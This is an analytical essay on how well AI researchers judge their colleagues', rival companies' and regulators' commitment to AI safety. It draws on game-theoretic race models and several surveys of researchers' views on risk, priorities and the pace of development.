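# How accurately AI researchers judge the safety commitment of their peers and regulators

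## What would it mean to be right about someone else's commitment to safety?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The people who build these systems work in universities, start-ups and a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Hardly any of them can decide about safety alone. A researcher who thinks a release should wait has to guess whether her colleagues would back her. A company that wants six more months of testing has to guess whether its competitors would use the time to overtake it. Both also have some idea of what to expect from regulators, meaning the legislatures, ministries and agencies that can make or enforce rules for AI developers.

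To tell whether a guess about someone else's commitment to safety is too generous or too suspicious, we first need to define a correct guess. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from research on other subjects. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017), a study of opinion on global warming in the United States and China, distinguishes first-order beliefs, which are what a person thinks about an issue, from second-order beliefs, which are what a person thinks other people think about it. "Safety should come before release dates" expresses a first-order belief, and "About 40% of my colleagues would agree with that" expresses a second-order one. A survey can check the guess about colleagues but not whether safety should come first. Someone can therefore be right about what their colleagues think of AI risk and still be wrong about the risk itself.

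### Attitude, promise and conduct

Commitment to safety here means readiness to give up time, money or market position to reduce harm from AI, but people look for it in different places. Some look at attitudes, which a person might admit only in private, some at public promises, and others at what people do when being careful requires a sacrifice.

Careful behaviour is weak evidence of commitment if the company gives up nothing for it, as when it postpones a model it could not have finished anyway. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list what a careful company may have to do: test during development, study a system's social effects before release, accept delays, and sometimes abandon a project that fails to meet a high bar. It may also lose revenue from products it declines to build, and the advantage of being first. They add that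 being first isn't always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's mistakes.

People's conduct can differ from their attitudes without anyone being a hypocrite. One of the oldest cases in *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023), a review of research on how groups misread themselves, is the psychologist Daniel Katz's survey of American college students, published with Floyd Allport in 1931. Most white fraternity members told Katz they did not personally object to admitting racial minorities. Most also consistently voted to keep minorities out, because they believed most members did not share their view. An observer who judged those students by their votes would have predicted the next vote correctly but got their opinions wrong. The same could happen at an AI company where most engineers would privately welcome a delay but nobody asks for one.

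### What to check the guess against

Researchers usually check guesses about a group's attitudes against what its members report when asked. Both questions must use the same wording, because wording affects how many people agree. Mildenberger and Tingley asked Americans whether they agreed that global warming is happening, then asked them to estimate, from 0 to 100, what percentage of the population would agree with the same statement. Comparing a guess about who "cares about safety" with a poll on release dates would produce a meaningless gap.

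Even when the questions match, survey results are an imperfect standard for judging predictions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a set of disputed statements and how many of their peers they thought would agree. Their predictions could be checked only against the answers of 327 qualifying respondents, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met the survey's publication criterion, and Americans were heavily over-represented compared with the membership of the field's main association. A prediction that misses the survey result might therefore still be close to the true level of agreement in the field.

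People may also overstate their own commitment. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, a meta-analysis of field studies, point out that where stigma or the wish to look good is strong, what respondents report about others may be more accurate than what they report about themselves. Some of the studies they cite tested for this and found little cause for concern, but a study of social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic did find a problem. Concern for safety is respectable among AI researchers, so the problem seems relevant here. If 70% of them profess it and a sceptical colleague guesses 55%, the survey alone can't show that the colleague is wrong.

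Judging a company's promise involves knowing what it promised and predicting whether it will keep its word. Anyone can look up the promise, but the prediction can't be checked until later. In March 2015, Mildenberger and Tingley asked members of the American public and scholars of international relations whether the United States and China would meet the climate goals that the two countries had announced the previous November. The American goal was for 2025 and the Chinese goals were for 2030, so the researchers could compare expectations only with other expectations. Vague wording makes predictions even harder to check. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Two honest observers could watch the same events and disagree about whether any project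 had met that description. Askell and colleagues, who cite the pledge, acknowledge in general terms that there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement on responsible development and breaking it.

A belief about a company's conduct can be checked against what the company did when being careful meant giving something up. There may be few such cases. If a company has never had to choose between running a safety test and keeping a lead over its rivals, a belief about which it would choose can't yet be checked. Intentions are also hard to infer from what a company has done. Askell and colleagues note that a company can underinvest in safety because it failed to foresee the consequences. An outsider who infers bad faith from this is right that the company underinvested but has mistaken its attitude.

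Judging regulators also requires distinguishing will from capacity. A legislature may have all the powers it needs but no wish to use them, while an agency may badly want to act but lack the staff, legal authority or technical knowledge. Askell and colleagues emphasise capacity, because good AI rules require a detailed understanding of the technology, regulators may react too slowly, and companies can generally relocate. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, an analysis of a possible race between states to build superintelligence, conclude that political will is the bigger obstacle, since the huge data centres involved would be easy to observe. These judgements are largely compatible, because Katzke and Futerman are considering a treaty between great powers, where the main technical task is to spot a very large project, and national rules on product safety require much more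 capacity. But a lack of will and a lack of capacity look alike from outside, because either can leave rules unenforced. A researcher who says "they won't do anything" may therefore be right about the outcome but wrong about the reason. To check the reason, one would look at votes, bills and budget requests for evidence of will, and at powers, expertise and completed investigations for evidence of capacity.

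### How a group can be wrong in two ways at once

Suppose a company has 100 researchers. Seventy of them think safety should come before release dates and thirty don't. Each of the hundred estimates how many share the pro-safety view. The seventy supporters answer 65% on average, and the thirty opponents answer 45%. The mean estimate for the whole group is

(70 × 65 + 30 × 45) / 100 = 59%,

which is 11 points below the true figure of 70%.

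That shortfall is an example of pluralistic ignorance: a group as a whole misjudges how common a view is among its own members. The 20-point gap between the two camps is an example of false consensus, in which people who hold a view estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do. Miller keeps the concepts apart by their statistics. Pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the group's actual average and the average that its members perceive; false consensus is a positive correlation between a person's own position and that person's estimate of others. Nothing stops both from occurring together. The name "false consensus" misleads a little here, because the supporters don't overestimate their support. They underestimate it too, only by less. (Why people make these errors is a question for psychology, and a later section takes it up.)

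Mildenberger and Tingley found this pattern in a March 2014 survey of 1,815 people in the United States. In the survey, 75% agreed that global warming is happening. Those who agreed and those who disagreed both underestimated this share on average, and those who disagreed underestimated it more.

The 59% is an average, and the error of a group's average estimate, called bias, is different from the error of a typical individual. If everyone in the example gives exactly their camp's average answer, supporters miss by 5 points and opponents by 25. The average miss is then 11 points, the same as the bias, because everyone errs in the same direction. If supporters instead estimate 79% and opponents 49%, the group's mean is exactly 70% and the bias disappears. But supporters now miss by 9 points and opponents by 21, for an average miss of 12.6, so individuals are slightly less accurate on average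 than before. Miller describes the errors of false consensus as cancelling out at the level of the group, but when the camps are unequal in size, that happens only if the smaller camp errs by more, as it does here.

Bursztyn and Yang measure individual accuracy and direction separately in the 53 papers in their main analysis. For accuracy, they count the share of people whose answer falls within half a standard deviation of the truth. For direction, they divide the number of people on the side of the truth where more people fall by the number on the other side. In Europe, for example, three people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it. The accuracy measure is lenient where the quantity varies widely, as incomes do, because half a standard deviation is then a wide margin and nearly everyone can fall within it. So a claim that researchers "misjudge their colleagues"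 is incomplete unless it states the direction and size of the error and the margin within which an answer counts as accurate.

### When a belief about a rival changes what a company should do

A wrong belief might make no difference. To see when it does, consider two companies that must each choose between being careful and rushing. The table below shows invented payoffs for company A. Company B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

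| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **A rushes** | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p to A, and rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. A does better by being careful when 4p > 2 + p, that is, when p > 2/3. So A should be careful if it is 80% sure that B will be careful, and should rush if it is 50% sure, even if its values and technology are the same in both cases.

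This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to be careful if and only if it is confident enough that the other will be. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

Askell and colleagues give the general rule. Write a for the payoff when both are careful, b for being careful alone, c for rushing alone and d for when both rush. Care pays if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

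In an assurance game, where a exceeds c and d exceeds b, the threshold is (d − b) / [(a − c) + (d − b)], which for the table is 2 / (1 + 2), or 2/3. Trust would be easier if mutual rushing became more dangerous. If d fell from 2 to 1, for example, the threshold would drop to 1/2.

If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 5, care is still worth 4p, but rushing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Care would be the better choice only if p were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, where rushing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both companies would be better off if both were careful. A perfect understanding of B's intentions would therefore not help Company A. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a paper on cooperation among artificial agents, contrasts the two games by motive: players in a stag hunt defect out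 of fear of an uncooperative partner, while players in a prisoner's dilemma defect out of both fear and greed. Accurate beliefs can remove unwarranted fear, but not greed.

Much therefore depends on which game AI developers are in, and the literature is divided on this. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence between states is a trust dilemma, because war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power would make even winning the race worse than mutual restraint. They illustrate the role of beliefs with a state that considers losing control of a superintelligence as bad as its rival building one. If the state sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that its rival will build if it holds back, it builds. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if it put the chance of its rival building below 10%.

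Other models start from payoffs that favour safety less. In the experimental game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development is the better choice in every round, and two players who are always unsafe score more per round than two who are always safe (2 against 1). A risk of disaster that builds up over the race turns this into a dilemma. Across the whole game, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety has the higher expected score once the maximum risk of disaster passes about 13%.

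Much therefore depends on how large the players think the danger is, and they may not agree. A company that takes the risk seriously may think it is in an assurance game, while a rival that doesn't may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues argue that if incautious companies underrate the risks, cautious ones have more reason to expect that nobody will reciprocate their restraint. So to predict a rival's conduct, a company also needs some idea of the rival's first-order beliefs. When the same companies interact repeatedly, the prospect of retaliation can make even a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game, so that beliefs about the other side matter again.

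A company's beliefs about regulators change the payoffs it expects. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where rushing alone yields 5, a regulator might impose a fine of 3 on any company that rushes. If A thinks there is an even chance of that, the expected fine is 1.5. A's expected payoff for rushing then falls to 3.5 if the other company is careful and 0.5 if it also rushes, so care has the higher expected payoff once p is above 1/2. A company that ruled out a fine would rush whatever the value of p. The chance of a fine depends on how likely the regulator is to want to act and how likely it is to be able to if it wants to, and a mistake about either would shift the decision.

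This simplifies a lot. Real companies can be more or less careful, they may misread each other's actions, and there are more than two of them. If A had four rivals that decided independently, and any one of them could spoil the benefit of care by rushing, A would need to be about 90% sure that each would be careful to be 2/3 sure that all four would.

### What each kind of error costs

In the first table, the gain from care over rushing is 3p − 2. Suppose the rival will be careful with probability 0.8, but A believes the probability is 0.6. A is too suspicious, rushes, and loses 0.4 in expectation. If the true probability is 0.5 and A believes it is 0.75, A is too trusting, stays careful, and loses 0.5 in expectation. If A believes 0.7 when the truth is 0.9, A loses nothing, because both values are above the threshold of 2/3 and A makes the right choice anyway.

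A's suspicion also harms others. When a suspicious A rushes past a careful B, B gets 0 instead of 4, and the table doesn't count the harm to anyone outside the two companies. Suspicion also spreads. Askell and colleagues describe trust as subject to virtuous and vicious cycles, since a company that visibly trusts its rival less gives the rival reason to trust it less in return. Two companies that would each have been careful if sure of the other can end up rushing, for 2 apiece. Each then sees the other rush, as it expected, even though it was wrong about the other's willingness to be careful.

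Among colleagues the stakes are smaller, but the pattern is similar. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic she thinks is important because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that the field doesn't value it. Too much trust can also do harm inside a company, because a researcher who is sure that everyone around her would object to a dangerous release may not bother to object herself.

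## How committed to safety do AI researchers say they are?

Several teams have surveyed AI researchers about safety, and the answers vary widely with the question. About 3% name human extinction as their greatest worry about AI, roughly a third want AI to progress more slowly, and more than 70% want more safety research. The same guess about how committed one's peers are to safety can therefore look like an overestimate compared with one of these figures and an underestimate compared with another.

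### Should safety have more priority?

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the project's fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The earlier surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

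Surveys have asked AI researchers how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it does now. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted it to get more priority. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers a similar question for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and 68% wanted more. AI Impacts found that 70% did in 2023, about the same as in 2022. The figure was 72% in the fourth wave, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results published by Portfolio.

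Support rose by 21 points in the first three years and by only 4 in the next five. Part of the early rise may be due to the change in survey team and sample. The AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare with one another because almost all the questions in the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) match those from 2016 and 2022.

Opinion may have changed even during the flat stretch after 2019. About a third of the 2023 respondents wanted "much more" priority for safety research, more than double the share in 2016. Answers are also relative to the current amount of safety research, which can change. If it has grown since 2016, someone who answered "more" in both 2016 and 2024 now wants a larger total amount. Someone who switched from "more" to "about the same" might care as much as before but be satisfied with the growth.

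Respondents' estimates of the danger moved more than their answers about priority. Asked for the probability that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median respondent gave 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This doubling may reflect only a modest shift in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the fourth wave, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

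### Slower, or stopped?

Researchers can want more safety research and also want AI to advance as fast as possible. AI Impacts also asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

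Some respondents must therefore want more safety research without wanting to slow down. If the same people answered both questions, this group makes up at least 38% of the sample (72% minus 34%). A researcher who assumes that colleagues calling for more safety research would also welcome a delay could be wrong about many of them.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This description fits a survey of 103 researchers that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. It does not fit the much larger AI Impacts survey, published two months before Sandle's article, in which the figure was 34%. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents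 wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, or about 55% in total. A quarter preferred the current pace.

Researchers may well have changed their minds between the two surveys, but differences in the questions and samples could also explain the rise from a third in 2024 to a majority in 2026. The Cybernews survey came after the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who spoke of fears that humanity could disappear within the decade, and Alliancy describes the climate around AI safety as increasingly tense. However, AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general, while Cybernews asked about frontier models and included a halt among the options. Cybernews also recruited people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra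 celui mai mare risc al AI*, whereas AI Impacts invited authors from six leading venues.

Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 55% figure would be about 10 points either way. That is too small to explain the whole 21-point gap, but nobody knows how much of the rest reflects a change in researchers' opinions. So far, the claim that most AI researchers now want to slow down rests on the answers of fewer than 60 people.

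### Why 3% and 78% can both be right

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London let respondents raise worries in their own words. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers in an online preprint archive, and they analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three.

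In the survey, the share for existential risk was 3.4%, lower than for malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). No single worry dominated. Karanam, the survey's main coder, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share for existential risk was about the same in universities and industry.

The 3.4% depends partly on where the coders drew their lines, and Karanam acknowledges that the coding involved subjective judgement. They put worries about "alignment and control", meaning whether AI systems will act on human values and stay under human control, in a separate category (4.0%). That category, rather than existential risk, included the worry that people were handing high-stakes decisions to AI without knowing whether it served their interests. Three other categories are closely related: advanced AI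 (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). All five add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one, so the great majority of respondents named something else even on the broadest count.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

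Both results can be true. Suppose 78 of 100 researchers worry about catastrophic risk, but only three rank it as their greatest worry. Then 78 will say it deserves concern, but only three will name it when asked what worries them most. Even if all 100 ranked it second, nobody would name it. We can therefore learn very little from the O'Donovan question about how many researchers care about existential risk, or from Field's about how much they care.

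The wording widens the gap further. "Catastrophic" covers more than "existential", because a disaster can kill millions without threatening the species. Field's statement is also about what researchers should worry about as part of their job, and a person can accept that duty without actually worrying. Field found that many of his experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so some of the 78% who agreed were endorsing a concern they had not examined closely.

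These comparisons are between different groups of people, and Field's respondents may simply have been more worried. The same pattern also appears within a single sample, in the fourth AI Impacts wave. When respondents rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making it easier to spread false information, 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% in a powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet half of the sample put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or higher. Many researchers evidently think a catastrophe is quite possible but are more concerned about other risks.

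AI researchers who are optimistic about AI often worry about it too, so a colleague's optimism doesn't necessarily mean a lack of concern. Of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Bao and co-authors' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

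The table sets the main results side by side.

| Survey | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' 2024 wave | Say how much priority safety research should have | 72% wanted more or much more |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' 2024 wave | Estimate the chance of extinction or a similar outcome | 51% gave at least 10% |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' 2024 wave | Choose the best global pace for the next five years | 34% chose slower |
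| Alliancy, on Cybernews's 2026 survey | Choose a pace for frontier development | About 55% chose slower or a temporary halt |
| Field | Agree or disagree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% agreed |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Name their one greatest worry | 3.4% named existential risk |

### Who answered?

All of these surveys reached only a small part of the field. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its fourth wave and received 2,052 responses (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 5,318 people who finished it were 5.3% of those invited.

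A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The 2023 wave had a response rate of 15%, and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum debated how much bias this could cause. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a case where researchers concerned about risk are three times as likely to answer as others. He estimated that the 40% of respondents who put at least a 10% chance on an extinction-like outcome would then correspond to only about 20% of all researchers.

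The same reasoning works for any of the results. If a share s of respondents hold a view, and people who hold it are r times as likely to respond as people who don't, the true share is

s / (s + r(1 − s)).

With s = 0.4 and r = 3, this gives 18%, close to Christiano's rough figure. For the 72% who want more safety research, r = 3 gives 46%, which is not a majority. The true share would be half if r were about 2.6. With a response rate of 10%, that means about 14% of supporters and fewer than 6% of everyone else would have answered the invitation, which is a big difference but not an absurd one.

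The survey could also understate the share of researchers who want more safety research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If people who want more safety research were half as likely to respond as others, the true share would be 84%.

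The gap between 3% and 78% is due far more to how the questions were worded than to who replied. Even if researchers whose greatest worry is existential risk were three times less likely to answer O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, their true share would still be just under 10%.

A gap in coverage is harder to correct with a formula. AI Impacts thinks its fourth wave probably has too few researchers from frontier developers, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. Among the respondents of O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The figures are therefore a reasonable, if rough, standard for judging what researchers believe about their field, but a poor one for judging what engineers at frontier developers believe about their colleagues.

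### The dispute over framing

Some critics object to the AI Impacts questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), complained that many of them took the perspective of people preoccupied with existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the survey treated respondents as experts with special insight into the future and asked them to put probabilities on a danger that the survey team had chosen. They think this hides how uncertain researchers are and does not let them describe risk in their own terms.

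Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey had to consider extinction-like outcomes in two different ways, and that there were four different questions about them across the sample. One limited the forecast to 100 years, and another asked respondents to divide their probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023 the median answer was 5% on three of the questions and 10% on the fourth. If the phrasing had produced the result, the medians should have differed more between questions.

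This is good evidence against the suspicion that one loaded sentence produced the number. It is weaker against Dietterich's complaint, because all four questions mentioned extinction and asked for a probability. Someone who had never thought about the matter might write 5% because zero seems overconfident. Researchers who share Dietterich's objection also have a reason to leave the questionnaire unfinished, and if they did, the remaining sample would be more worried than the field.

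However, respondents have not simply agreed with whatever the questions suggested. The 2016 wave, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), included an excerpt from computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument about the dangers of highly advanced AI, which a sceptic might call leading. Yet half of those asked about the argument that AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" by rapidly improving itself thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct.

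Some of AI Impacts' other results depend heavily on phrasing. In the fourth wave, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. They gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation by 2098. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts says it is unclear why the answers are 56 years apart. Its extinction figures have depended much less on phrasing, at least across the variations it has tried.

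The open question was also slanted, because O'Donovan and colleagues allowed only one worry, which favoured problems that people see in the news or in their daily work over a remote disaster, however terrible. They still present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in AI safety and the media. The figure corrects the impression that most AI researchers mainly fear extinction, but it doesn't show that they consider extinction unlikely, because O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask about its likelihood.

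### What nobody asked them to give up

If commitment means willingness to make sacrifices for safety, none of these surveys measures it. Respondents said what society should prioritise, how likely a disaster was or what troubled them most, but their answers didn't commit them to doing anything. Someone can want "much more" safety research and assume that other people will fund and do it.

A few survey questions come closer to measuring commitment. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, respondents had to choose between two goals, and 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. For most academics, though, this choice would have been easy because they were never going to build artificial general intelligence.

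O'Donovan and colleagues asked about a restriction that would cost AI companies money. Of respondents in industry, 43% said companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, close to the 47% in universities. Two thirds of the whole sample also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects. Both results suggest that some researchers would accept limits on their own field. But copyright is a different issue from catastrophic risk, and "industry" includes many firms that will never train a frontier model.

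AI Impacts asked about the *global* pace of AI progress. A global slowdown would delay respondents' own work but wouldn't put them behind their rivals, so a researcher could sincerely choose "slower" and still oppose a six-month delay at her own company while its competitors carried on. To find out what she would sacrifice for safety, a survey would have to specify the length of a delay and who else was taking part, or ask how much of her team's computing budget she would give up for safety testing.

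## How well do AI researchers predict what their colleagues think?

Very few surveys have asked AI researchers to guess their colleagues' views as well as give their own. The most relevant to safety is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael and colleagues ran among natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022. On average, its 327 respondents guessed almost exactly how many of their colleagues thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they were off by 30 percentage points on how many thought bigger models would solve the field's problems. Individual respondents' guesses were much less accurate than these averages suggest.

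### Five bands and their midpoints

Respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree" for each of 32 statements, such as that the field focuses too much on scaling up its models. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option so that even people who were nearly undecided would pick a side. Those who couldn't could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little about it, or decline to answer. No more than 20% gave one of these responses to any statement, and the percentages below exclude them.

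After each group of statements, respondents predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, whether strongly or weakly. "Colleagues" here meant everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and not just the people who took the survey. Respondents chose one of five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. To calculate an average, Michael and colleagues treated each answer as the midpoint of its band, so 0–20% counted as 10%, 20–40% as 30%, and so on. If two people in ten choose 20–40%, five choose 40–60% and three choose 60–80%, their average prediction is

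(2 × 30 + 5 × 50 + 3 × 70) / 10 = 52%.

With this method, if the true share is 59% and every respondent picks the correct band, the average prediction is 50%, nine points too low. For the average to reach 57%, about a third of respondents would have to pick the next band up while the rest picked the correct one. An average close to the truth therefore can't show that most respondents knew the answer, since wrong guesses may have cancelled out.

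For their survey statements, Michael and colleagues looked for issues on which researchers disagreed in public, especially ones where people seemed to see themselves as a minority or assumed they were the majority. Researchers probably misjudge one another more on such issues than on most, so the survey may exaggerate how badly they know each other's views in general.

### Close on risk, less close on ethics

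The table gives the results for the statements most closely related to safety. One concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Michael and colleagues deliberately left undefined. They told respondents to answer according to the definition they thought the field should use.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily use for harm | 59% | 57% |
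| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding AGI, with its risks and benefits, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Ethical considerations can conflict with scientific progress | 74% | 59% |
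| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |

On misuse, catastrophe and AGI, the average prediction was within two points of the actual figure. Michael and colleagues call AGI a known controversy because researchers knew that their field was split on it.

The match on catastrophe is surprising because respondents disagreed about what the statement meant. Some dismissed it because they thought nobody would put an AI in control of nuclear weapons, while others thought that a mistake by an AI with a much smaller role could be disastrous at a tense moment. One of the survey's organisers adds, in the forum post *Survey of NLP Researchers*, that some had in mind a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions and triggers a weapons launch. A commenter noted that "plausible" might mean a chance of at least 1% to one person and merely "not impossible" to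 another. So respondents had to predict how their colleagues would read the statement as well as what they believed. Another commenter, who was interested in AI alignment, had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or to think it could be catastrophic. That is only one person's comment, but people outside a field may judge it less accurately than its members do.

Michael and colleagues also describe the predictions on regulation as accurate on average, though they were six points too low. Almost a third of respondents (31%) thought that no more than 20% of their colleagues wanted governments to regulate NLP systems, when about two in five did. If those respondents guessed 10% on average, the others must have guessed about 46% on average to bring the overall figure to 35%, so most respondents were about right or slightly too high. The low guesses are more striking because Michael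 and colleagues meant the statement to cover any regulation at all.

The last two rows of the table suggest that researchers underestimated how seriously their colleagues took ethics. Respondents expected nearly half the field to regard the main ethical problems as matters of data quality and accuracy, but only a quarter did. They also underestimated how many colleagues accept that ethics and science can conflict. This second error is harder to interpret because, judging by the written comments, people who denied the conflict often cared about ethics and meant that unethical progress isn't real progress.

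### The 30-point errors

Scaling means improving AI systems by making models larger and training them with more data and computing power. The survey included an extreme version of the case for scaling, which holds that scaling up existing techniques with the resources that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% of respondents agreed. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, which was the largest error in the survey.

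The error on interdisciplinary work was nearly as large, but in the opposite direction. Respondents predicted that 53% of their colleagues would agree that NLP researchers should give more priority to insights from fields such as sociolinguistics and cognitive science, but 82% did. Only 11% chose the correct band. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues thought the field focused too much on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models (88% agreed, 65% predicted), and how many thought NLP research would have a positive effect on the world (87% agreed, 71% predicted).

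Across all 32 statements, the average prediction was off by about 12 points. It was within two points of the truth on seven statements and off by more than ten on nineteen.

Respondents also misjudged their colleagues on a question that used rankings instead of bands, so the banded format can't explain all the errors. Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, then asked respondents to rank the answers by how popular they expected each to be. The most popular answer, with 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Only 12% of respondents expected it to come first, and its average predicted rank was third. A fifth of respondents seem to have filled in the ranking upside down, so Michael and colleagues reversed their answers, which made little difference to the results.

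### Loud voices or safe guesses?

Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers give too much weight to their most outspoken peers. People learn what their field thinks from invited talks, panel discussions and social media, where prominent and controversial speakers get most of the attention. In 2022 much of the excitement was about ever-larger models, so a researcher who followed the discussion could easily have overestimated how many colleagues shared it. Similarly, critics fiercely attacked strict rules on anonymous peer review on Twitter, and respondents guessed that 51% of the field supported the rules, when 63% did.

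Michael and colleagues also mention a duller possibility, which is that people who don't know the answer guess something near 50%. This would explain the two biggest errors just as well, because 17% became 47% and 82% became 53%. It would also take some of the shine off the good results on risk. On misuse, AGI and regulation the field happened to be fairly evenly divided, and someone who ticked 40–60% without reading the statements would have been at most nine points out on each. Of the seven statements on which the average prediction was within two points, five had true shares between 51% and 60%. (Catastrophe is an exception. The average of 37% is well below the middle, so respondents evidently knew that this was a minority view.)

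Some of the errors help separate the two explanations, because a drift towards 50% can't move a prediction past 50% or further away from it. Half of respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, but the average prediction was 38%. 61% agreed that at least one of the most-cited systems of 2030 would draw on linguistics or cognitive science, and the prediction was 42%. Two thirds thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific value, and the prediction was 48%. Respondents must have had some reason to think these views were unpopular, and the amount of talk about scaling could plausibly explain at least the first two errors. The prediction on regulation was also further from 50% than the actual figure, at 35% compared with 41%.

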